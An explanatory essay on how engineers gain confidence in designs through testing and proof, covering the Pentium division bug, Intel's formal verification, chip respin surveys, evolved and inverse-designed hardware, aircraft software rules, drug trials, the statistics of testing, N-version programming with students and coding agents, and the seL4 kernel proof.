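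Intel's Pentium produced two bits of the answer at each step of a division, while its predecessor, the 486, produced one. The Pentium looked up each base-four digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, five of which contained 0 when they should have contained 2. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, so later digits could make up for one that was slightly too high or too low, but they could contribute at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, or 2/3 of a unit in the current place. If 2.6 units remain, a digit of 2 leaves 0.6, which later digits can supply, but a digit of 0 leaves all 2.6, which is too much for them to supply.

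Random testing had little chance of finding this fault. Only about one random division in 9 billion went wrong, so a million tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of exposing it. But real calculations do not use random numbers, and some inputs were far more likely to trigger it. If you subtract a millionth from each of two whole numbers below 100 and divide one result by the other on the flawed chip, about one division in 400 has an error of at least one part in a million.

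The cause is disputed. Intel blamed a mistake in a script that copied the table into the circuit. *Core Technologies* (1995), from the computer magazine BYTE, adds that nobody checked the copy. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, worked out the table's contents by examining the transistors under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, along the edge of the region that should contain 2. They fit a mathematical mistake better than a copying error. The circuit looked up each digit using a slightly rounded-down value, so the table's designers had to lower some of the boundaries between regions by 1/8. They seem to have wrongly lowered this boundary too.

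Comparing the circuit with the original table would have revealed the fault if Intel is right, but not if Shirriff is right that the original table was wrong. Coverage would not have helped much, because the designers thought no division could reach those entries and so had no reason to list them for testing. Shirriff's evidence comes from the chip itself and seems stronger, though he can only infer how the mistake happened.

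Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found the fault while adding the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). He calculated each reciprocal by two methods and ran the work on several computers. In October 1994 he noticed that a Pentium and a 486 disagreed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the difference to the reciprocal of 824,633,702,441, then spent two weeks ruling out other causes, including his compiler, which did have a bug. One test used a Pentium on display in an office supply shop. Nicely could find the fault without knowing how the chip divided because he had other computers to compare it with.

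Intel had already found the fault in its own tests that summer or slightly earlier, apparently while working on its next processor, and had quietly corrected the design. It estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested that errors could occur every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Nicely and Shirriff largely agree with Intel about the risk to ordinary users. But anyone could reproduce the error at home, and customers were angry that Intel would replace the chip only if they could show that they needed the accuracy. On 20 December, Intel promised a replacement to anyone who asked, in a press release filed with US regulators in its *8-K* (1994). Replacing and writing off the chips cost $475 million, according to Intel's *1994* annual report.

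Intel fixed the table by putting 2 in every unused entry above the faulty boundary and in the matching entries for negative numbers, so no division could read a wrong 0. The new table also needed about a third less circuitry because it no longer had to reproduce a jagged edge.

### Proofs instead of tests at Intel

After the recall, Intel increasingly used proof to check arithmetic. On its next processor, the Pentium Pro, proving the floating-point circuits correct was a one-off research project. On the Pentium 4, proof was part of normal development and found more than 100 bugs. The engineers thought about 20 of these would have got through all the other checks before manufacture. One of these was in multiplication and affected about one pair of random inputs in 5 × 10^20. The engineers believed it could have led to another recall.

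For the Core i7, proof became the main method of checking the execution cluster. Kaivola and colleagues used symbolic simulation, which feeds the circuit letters instead of 0s and 1s and produces a formula for each output. A computer then compares that formula with the one in the specification. A single run can cover every possible input. This worked directly for most of the cluster's more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks each instruction, but the engineers had to split multiplication and division into stages. The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. The team was about the same size as one that relied on testing, or slightly larger. Because the design kept changing, they reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

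The engineers still simulated the cluster extensively at first and did a moderate amount of stress testing, but they dropped random testing aimed at coverage. They also turned the assumptions about the rest of the chip into checks that ran whenever anyone simulated the whole processor. These checks showed that many of the assumptions needed correcting.

Three bugs in the execution cluster got through to the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster. Tests of the whole chip had caught two others before manufacture. The engineers blame an incorrect specification for three of the five bugs and unfinished proofs for the other two. In one case, the cluster followed its agreed rules for communicating with the memory cluster, but those rules made the processor report the wrong kind of error.

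These results come from the team that did the work, and nobody checked the same cluster by conventional testing for comparison. The execution cluster was also a favourable choice, because symbolic simulation works best on circuits where data flows straight through, and the team could reuse methods and code from earlier projects. Still, three escaped bugs is a good result for a block this large, and the engineers were candid about what they had missed.

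Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof had not already replaced more testing. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs first, so adding a few proofs seems to achieve little. Proving part of a block saves hardly any testing, because testers still need to exercise that part to look for bugs elsewhere. Intel reduced its testing effort only when it relied on proof to check a whole cluster.

### How often the first chip is good enough

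If engineers find a serious problem in the first manufactured chips, they may need a respin, which is another manufacturing run with a corrected design. First-silicon success means reaching production without a respin. Respins are expensive. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) puts the cost of a set of masks for 3-nanometre chips, then among the most advanced, at tens of millions of dollars.

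A respin means that the checks before manufacture missed something, or that the design had to change for another reason, such as a new requirement. In either case, the change comes before production, so a respin does not mean that anyone sold a faulty product. A chip with an undetected fault like the Pentium's, however, could count as a first-silicon success. Some companies expect to find bugs in the first manufactured chips, as Intel did when it planned months of work on them.

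Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2007, had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on manufactured chips (IC/ASIC) and 284 on FPGA designs. Among the IC/ASIC participants, 5% reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification took 49% of project time on average, and most projects were behind schedule.

Among those working on FPGAs, 98% reported that at least one non-trivial bug had reached production, though this measures something different from the other group's figure. Engineers can often correct an FPGA by loading a new design into it, without paying for new masks, so they have less reason to hold a product back.

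Higher estimates of verification time are common. Liu and colleagues write that verification often takes up to 70% of the development cycle. Their chart, from the 2024 survey, shows how projects vary, so 70% is the upper end, while 49% is an average.

### How far to trust the survey

Siemens EDA has an interest in these results because it sells tools to companies that worry about respins. The 2025 article that warns of falling success rates ends by recommending a Siemens product. For the 2024 survey, the company hired Wilson Research Group and left its own sales team's customers off the invitation list, according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). But Siemens EDA staff designed the questions and analysed the answers.

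The sample is not typical of all chips, because many participants worked on central processors, graphics processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated designs. Projects for simpler chips may well do better. The 5% figure also represents only 16 of the 320 participants, who were not a random sample, and more than one may have described the same chip. A random sample would make the figure accurate to within two or three percentage points, so chance alone would not explain the fall since 2024, but that margin does not apply here.

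Earlier results are harder to compare. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives rates of 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), participants up to 2022 came from industry mailing lists, including the members of Siemens's own training site. Since 2024 they have come from a company that supplies survey participants, and they seem to include more people responsible for whole systems. Part of the drop from 24% to 14% may therefore be due to the change in participants. However, the 2024 report says that its participants still came from industry lists. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable because recruitment stayed much the same, although an unusual number of people skipped certain questions in 2024.

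Nobody has established why the rate fell, as Harry Foster, who runs the study, acknowledges in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Errors in logic remain a major cause of respins, but participants also reported problems with firmware (the software built into a device), security, safety, power and timing. Foster suspects that the kind of complexity has changed. In Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he explains that a product can fail because of how its parts interact, even when each block is correct, coverage has reached its target, proofs have succeeded and software has booted in emulation. The Core i7 bug in the rules between two clusters was of this kind. Foster has also suggested that carmakers, cloud companies and others new to chip design underestimate how much verification they need. Both explanations are plausible,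 but the survey can't show how much either contributes.

### AI in chip verification

The 2026 survey was the first in the series to report on the use of AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants said their teams used AI or machine learning beyond trials, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated across the verification process. The question covered older machine-learning and optimisation methods as well as language models, so 82.8% is not the share of teams using coding agents. The most common uses were finding the causes of failures, generating tests and analysing coverage. Participants named integration with existing tools, data quality and availability, and trust in the results, rather than cost, as the main obstacles.

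Suppliers are trying to connect more of the steps in chip development. In September 2026, Synopsys announced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents for developing chips autonomously, and planned to make it generally available by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

An AI model that describes what the queue's RTL does might write the assertion "a full queue refuses every new item", which would preserve the bug, just as a test written after the code can. Liu and colleagues survey research suggesting that a model can avoid this. In one project, GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote correct assertions for RTL that contained bugs, and these assertions exposed previously unknown faults. But the researchers first spent 23 rounds running its assertions in a proof tool, working out what was wrong with them, and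 giving the model explicit rules. Another group checks AI-written tests by running them on several possibly imperfect AI-written versions of the circuit and looking for patterns in the failures that point to a mistake in the tests.

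## Which other fields accept designs that nobody fully explains?

Digital chip designers can read the RTL, even if they never look at the gates. Engineers in some other fields have relied on tests with nothing comparable to read, either because theory was too weak to predict how a design would perform or because a computer had produced a shape nobody could explain. Drug regulators often have no agreed explanation for why a medicine works. Makers of aircraft software, by contrast, must be able to explain why each piece of code is there.

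### Propellers without a usable theory

In 1916, aircraft designers had theories of propellers, including one that treated each blade as a row of small wings, but these did not predict performance accurately enough to choose between designs. William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford University spent the next ten years taking measurements instead. They systematically varied blade shape, airstream speed and rotation speed, as *The Durand Lesley Propeller Collection* (2015) describes.

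They tested models in a wind tunnel, so they needed a rule for applying the results to full-size propellers. The main rule is to compare the two at the same value of V/(nD), where V is the speed of the air, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. A one-metre model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 24 metres per second has a ratio of 0.8. A three-metre propeller turning 20 times a second has the same ratio at 48 metres per second, so its efficiency should be about the same. The match is not exact, because the larger propeller's blade tips travel around their circle at 188 metres per second, twice as fast as the model's, and air behaves differently as blades approach the speed of sound.

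Durand and Lesley therefore checked their models against real flights. In a 1926 report for the US government's aeronautics committee, they compared five propellers on an aeroplane with matching models in the tunnel. Thrust and power consumption were both 6 to 10% higher in flight. Efficiency is thrust times speed divided by power, so these differences largely cancelled out and the efficiencies were close. A designer could allow for the errors in thrust and power without knowing the cause.

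In his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, the aeronautical engineer turned historian Walter Vincenti used the case of propeller design to argue that testing systematic variations of a design gives engineers data they can use before anyone has an adequate theory. He considered this knowledge quite different from the insights of scientific research, and the Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* finds the same distinction in his work on a 19th-century railway bridge. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti recalls directing similar tests himself between 1946 and 1948, on wings at supersonic speeds in a wind tunnel.

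People had still chosen the shapes of Durand and Lesley's propellers, and they knew what each measurement of the blade meant. Similar propellers also performed similarly, so a designer could estimate how a new one would perform from the two most similar propellers that Durand and Lesley had tested.

### An antenna from an evolutionary algorithm

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, with antennas that software had designed. The software used evolutionary algorithms, which start with random designs, score each one, and randomly change the better ones to produce new designs. Engineers chose the basic form, a single bent wire, and wrote the fitness function, the formula that scores each design. Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two such algorithms, one that evolved a list of numbers describing the antenna and one that evolved a branching set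 of instructions for building it.

Physicists understand antennas very well, and a simulator can calculate how a given piece of wire will radiate. But the only reason for each bend was that the antenna as a whole scored well.

The team built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm. Hornby and colleagues report that both outperformed the antenna that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues identify the contractor's antenna as a quadrifilar helix, a standard type made of four spiral wires. The team made this comparison itself, but based it on measurements of real antennas.

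Then NASA changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the requirements for the antenna. The two antennas were already in flight-qualification testing, which checks that equipment can withstand launch and conditions in space. The engineers adjusted the algorithms, mostly the fitness functions, and ran them again without trying to work out which bends to change. According to Tech Briefs, they had designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month, and NASA approved one for the mission.

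An antenna suits this approach because its specification consists mainly of how strongly it must radiate in each direction at certain frequencies, which engineers can measure on the ground. Nobody could repair the antenna in orbit, but the tests before launch covered most of what it would have to do there.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

The radio chips in phones and car radars contain metal structures as well as transistors. At very high frequencies, the exact shape of the metal determines which signals pass through and which bounce back. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions through repeated simulation. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead uses inverse design, in which software starts from the required behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it. The shape can be almost any pattern of metal on a grid.

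There are far too many patterns to try them all. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) describes a chip with three layers of metal and two layers of connections between them, where each square of the grid has 13 valid configurations. Even a 10 × 10 grid would have 13^100 possible layouts, or about 2.5 × 10^111. Simulating a layout in full is slow, so the Princeton group trained a neural network to predict the results, and software uses these predictions to search for promising layouts. The group has made some of the resulting chips and measured their performance.

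*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) gives measurements for one amplifier whose output structure looks arbitrary. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz, a very wide range. Its maximum output varied between 16.7 and 19.5 dBm (roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts) across that range, and its efficiency was between 16% and 24.7%.

Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues published a more general version of the method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. Sengupta said of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", in a Princeton press release that Wireless Design Online ran as *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025). He also said the AI sometimes produces faulty designs, which people have to correct.

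*End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) describes the group's later software, which also chooses the circuit around the metal structures and produces a layout ready for manufacture. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Sengupta wrote in a later magazine article that one of the group's models generates a structure in about six minutes and that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Those are the developer's own comparisons. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* more cautiously reports that the layouts matched, and in some cases outperformed, those of experienced engineers. In May 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California also announced a method for finding unconventional radio chip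 designs, described in Gruet's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026).

Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) warn in *K-TRAIL* that errors in the neural network's predictions can steer the search towards layouts that fail in a full simulation. In one case they show, adding a single square of metal substantially changed how much of the signal got through. A propeller designer could safely estimate how a design between two tested ones would perform, but here a layout that differs by one square may need a new simulation. Saha and colleagues therefore keep the full simulator as the final check on every design.

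Measurements of a few prototypes also don't show how such chips would perform in mass production or after years of use. The Princeton group seems to recognise that engineers may want designs they can understand. ISSCC KB's *Princeton University* lists a 2026 paper on amplifiers whose style can range from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Electronics For You explains that the more conventional layouts are easier to analyse, debug and validate, so an engineer can choose them at the expense of some performance.

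### Thompson's evolved circuit

In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a chip, without a simulator. The circuit had to distinguish between square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. One cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, while a signal passes through one of the chip's cells in a few nanoseconds. Thompson (1997) recalls in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that many people thought the task impossible.

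The chip was an FPGA with a grid of 64 × 64 reconfigurable cells, and Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits determined what those 100 cells did and how they connected to their neighbours. The algorithm began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the algorithm produced the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with higher scores. Each test took five seconds, and the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

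Thompson's earlier experiments scored the output only on whether it was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, and they failed. Scoring by average voltage worked better because it rewarded very small improvements.

The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. Thompson thought the output waveforms at generation 2,550 would have seemed "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small amplifier that normally settles at 0 or 1, but the test didn't require the gates inside the circuit to settle. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100.

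Thompson then found that he could hold 68 of the 100 cells at a constant value without affecting the result. Some of the other 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Two active connections passed through one of these cells, but its own output was connected to nothing. Holding that output constant still severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

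During evolution the chip's temperature had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the two tones briefly but repeatedly jumped to the wrong voltage. When he loaded the same design into a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse on another chip of the same model. After 100 more generations of evolution in the new position, the circuit worked perfectly again.

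Later analysis explained some of this. The unconnected cells were next to wires whose exact delays affected the output. But the analysis did not identify the physical effect that let the circuit register how long each input pulse lasted while showing no detectable activity during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. The analysis did establish that each pulse reset the circuit to a fixed state, so the circuit was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after running correctly for a long time, which a five-second test could not have shown.

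The algorithm had fitted its design to the test, including conditions Thompson had not meant to include, such as the room temperature and the particular patch of silicon. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. That should produce sturdier circuits, but they could still depend on something nobody had thought to vary. Conventional digital design largely avoids the problem by requiring signals to settle before the next clock tick, so that small differences between chips rarely matter. This approach uses more silicon, but testing the logic on one chip also provides evidence about others.

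### Aircraft software

Regulators do not let aircraft makers rely on testing the finished software alone, partly because tests cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation demands. In the United States and Europe, aircraft makers usually satisfy regulators by following DO-178C, a standard from 2011. Its rules get stricter with the harm a failure could cause, from Level E software, which cannot affect safety and is exempt, to Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash.

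One of the main requirements is traceability, which means that engineers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and be able to trace the code back to a requirement. If the tests never run some of the code, someone has to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing or whether the code should not be there. Thompson could not have linked each of his 32 cells to a requirement.

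DO-178C also requires more thorough tests for more critical software. Suppose a program lets the engines reverse thrust only if the wheels are turning, the aircraft's weight is on them and the throttle is at idle. One test with all three conditions true and one with all three false would run every line and produce both results. For Level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of the second "and", the original two tests would pass, but the set of four would expose the mistake.

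The standard allows some code to go unread. A company can use a program to generate code and skip some of the usual checks on the result if it qualifies the generator, which means providing evidence that the generator is reliable. Qualifying a tool that could put an error into Level A software is about as demanding as developing Level A software. The rules are easier for a tool that only checks code, because it could miss an error but not create one. Engineers do not have to qualify a tool if they fully check its output by other means. Compilers usually do not need qualification because engineers test the compiled program.

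None of this guarantees that the requirements are right. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. By most accounts, the software did what Boeing had specified.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine accepts drugs that nobody can fully explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still do not agree on how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Since 1962, US law has required companies to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective, but it does not require them to show why the drug works.

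Randomised trials make this possible. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative, such as a placebo. The two groups should then be similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought of, so a large difference in how they fare is probably due to the drug. Software testers have no equivalent, since even random tests depend on a well-chosen range of inputs and a reliable way to tell whether the outputs are correct.

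Trials are worse at finding rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. Trials may also exclude people who are pregnant or have several illnesses, and may end long before some patients would stop taking the drug. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and can require new warnings or further studies.

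Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those on a placebo. The trial was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Scientists knew quite well how the drug relieved pain, because chemists had designed it to block a particular enzyme. This understanding was most useful for suggesting what to test. It had led some pharmacologists to suspect that Vioxx might promote blood clots, but they needed trials to find out how serious the danger was.

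Drug trials also have an advantage over software tests. Every tablet contains the same active molecule, so a trial's results still apply to tablets made years later, whereas a program may need retesting after each revision.

### Four features that make tests more or less trustworthy

The cases differ in how clear the specification is, how closely the tests resemble real use, how much harm a failure does, and whether anyone can correct a fault later.

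| Case | Specification | Tests compared with real use | Cost of failure | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durand and Lesley's propellers | Clear: thrust and efficiency at given speeds | Scale models, then some flights | Mostly poor performance | Fit a different propeller |
| ST5 antenna | Clear: radiation by direction and frequency | Close, including simulated launch conditions | Lost contact with a research satellite | None after launch |
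| Princeton radio chips | Clear electrical targets | Close for prototypes, less so for mass production | A wasted manufacturing run | Make a new chip |
| Thompson's circuit | Clear for the tones, but silent on temperature | A real chip, but one spot and a narrow range of temperatures | Almost nothing | Continue evolution |
| Aircraft software | Detailed, but possibly wrong | A small share of possible flight conditions | Potentially hundreds of lives | Update it, perhaps while aircraft stay grounded |
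| Drugs | Clear for benefits, open-ended for harms | Real patients, but selected ones and for a limited time | Injury or death | Change the warnings or withdraw the drug |

The ST5 antenna suggests that engineers can accept an unexplained design, even one they cannot fix later, if they can specify what it has to do and test it under realistic conditions. Drug trials leave more uncertainty about harm, but regulators accept this because patients need treatment and doctors can stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be dangerous. Failures in aircraft software can be disastrous, and engineers cannot test every condition it might encounter, so regulators have good reason to ask for explanations as well as test results.

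A clear target is not enough. Thompson's circuit had the simplest task of all and performed it perfectly under test, but a light bulb could disturb it. Generalising from such well-known cases is also somewhat risky, because people are more likely to publish and remember an unexplained design that worked than one that failed in the laboratory.

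## How much confidence can tests and proofs give?

Engineers can calculate how much confidence in a program a run of successful tests justifies. That confidence is often enough for ordinary software but falls far short of what a flight-control system needs. Proof can cover every possible input, but only for the parts of a system that somebody has described mathematically.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program gives wrong answers for a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. A tester picks *n* of those inputs at random, independently of one another. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes, set this probability to 5%:

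(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. If all *n* tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 passes, this bound is about 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

The 95% means that a program with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular program has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may not be 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such programs usually are.

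If the leap-year program that is wrong about 1900 passes 100 random tests, the tester can say only that its failure rate is below 3%, which is true but not very reassuring. The owners of a website that handles a million requests a day can put its failure rate below one in a million after three days without seeing an error, as long as they would have noticed one.

### A billion hours without a failure

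The same reasoning applies to running time. If a system fails at a constant rate, after *T* hours without a failure the rate is below 3/*T* per hour with 95% confidence. For flight controls and other systems whose failure could kill people, a common target is no more than one failure in 10^9 hours. Demonstrating this takes 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies tested side by side would still need about 340 years.

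In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

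They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how the rate has fallen as programmers removed bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years of testing.

Systems that rarely receive inputs can be tested in less time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly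 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### When the bound does not hold

The bound applies only to inputs like those the tester used. A million random divisions on the flawed Pentium would probably all have passed, and the tester could correctly have concluded that the failure rate for random numbers was below 3 in a million. But for fractions just below small whole numbers, about one division in 400 went noticeably wrong. The bound also requires independent tests, so a thousand tests that differ only in the customer's name may show little more than one test.

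A weak oracle loosens the bound, which doubles to 6/*n* if the oracle detects only half of all wrong answers. If the oracle never detects a certain kind of error, perhaps because it contains the same misunderstanding as the program, then passing any number of tests gives no information about how common that error is.

The bound also applies to only one version of the program. Fixing a bug creates a new program, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. In practice the old results are still some evidence, since most of the code is the same, but programmers can't use the formula to work out how much. This is a problem for teams whose coding agents change the code many times a day.

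An adversary can make the failure rate irrelevant. Suppose a login program lets anyone in who enters one particular 64-bit number. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding it. The tester would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in a billion, but an attacker who discovers the number by studying the code can use it every time.

### Why two checks may be worth less than they seem

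Most projects use several checks, and the share of bugs that gets past all of them depends on how often the checks miss the same bugs. Suppose tests miss 10% of bugs and reviewers also miss 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, which is correct only if reviewers miss 10% of the bugs that the tests missed. If they miss half of those, 5% of all bugs get through. If they miss all of them, 10% get through, the same as with tests alone.

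This can happen even if the two checks have nothing in common, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose a fifth of all bugs are hard, and each check misses 45% of the hard ones and 1.25% of the easy ones, or 10% overall. Even if the checks miss bugs independently within each group, about 4% of all bugs will get past both, four times the 1% you get by multiplying 10% by 10%.

Some engineers have tried to make failures independent through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program. The versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli give an example where each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 10^8 hours. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere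 from zero to about one failure in 100 hours.

Testing the three versions together does not easily show which figure is right. If two versions failed together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to use simulated radar readings to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

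Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs.

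About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs sometimes had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Several students checked the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° when the points are in line, but more than one student forgot about 180°. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on those 37 inputs.

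Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. They studied one problem, and their longest program had 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. After supporters of the method attacked the study, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some of them of misstating the findings.

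### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, each of which wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. But at least two programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

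The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

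Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting among every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they call the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, more than half of the single-program average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Voting is good at overruling such a program, but it did much less to correct the shared mistake. The worst groups still failed 419 times. If three programs each failed 419 times independently, a wrong answer would win the vote only about once in two million tests.

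AI reviewers may share blind spots with the agents whose code they check, but failures do not always overlap this much. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared the output of several compilers on random programs and never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. They suggest this is because compilers use different internal representations of programs. Matching wrong results are a narrower kind of overlap than Knight and Leveson counted, since two compilers can fail on the same program and give different wrong results.

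Combining different kinds of check seems more promising than repeating one kind. If each of two checks is strong where the other is weak, together they can miss fewer faults than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict.

### An operating-system kernel with a proof

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. A kernel has complete control of the machine, so a bug can undermine every program that runs on it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows.

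The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a detailed model of how it does it, and the final program in C. They then proved that the model does only what the specification allows, and that the C does only what the model allows. Most of the work went into proving invariants, such as that the backward links in a list always match the forward links. The team proved more than 150 of these, and for each one had to show that every operation in the kernel preserved it, even operations that did not use the data structure involved.

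The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has 200,000 lines. The C took about two person-months to write, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Nearly half of the proof effort went into reusable tools and methods, and the team thought that proving a similar kernel correct would take six person-years.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, testing and student projects had found 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or make it insecure. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre behind the project, also report about 150 bugs in the design and another 150 in the specification.

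Changes to the kernel can take a lot of work. Adding one simple operation took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. But a change to how programs reply to each other, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to verify because it broke assumptions throughout the proof.

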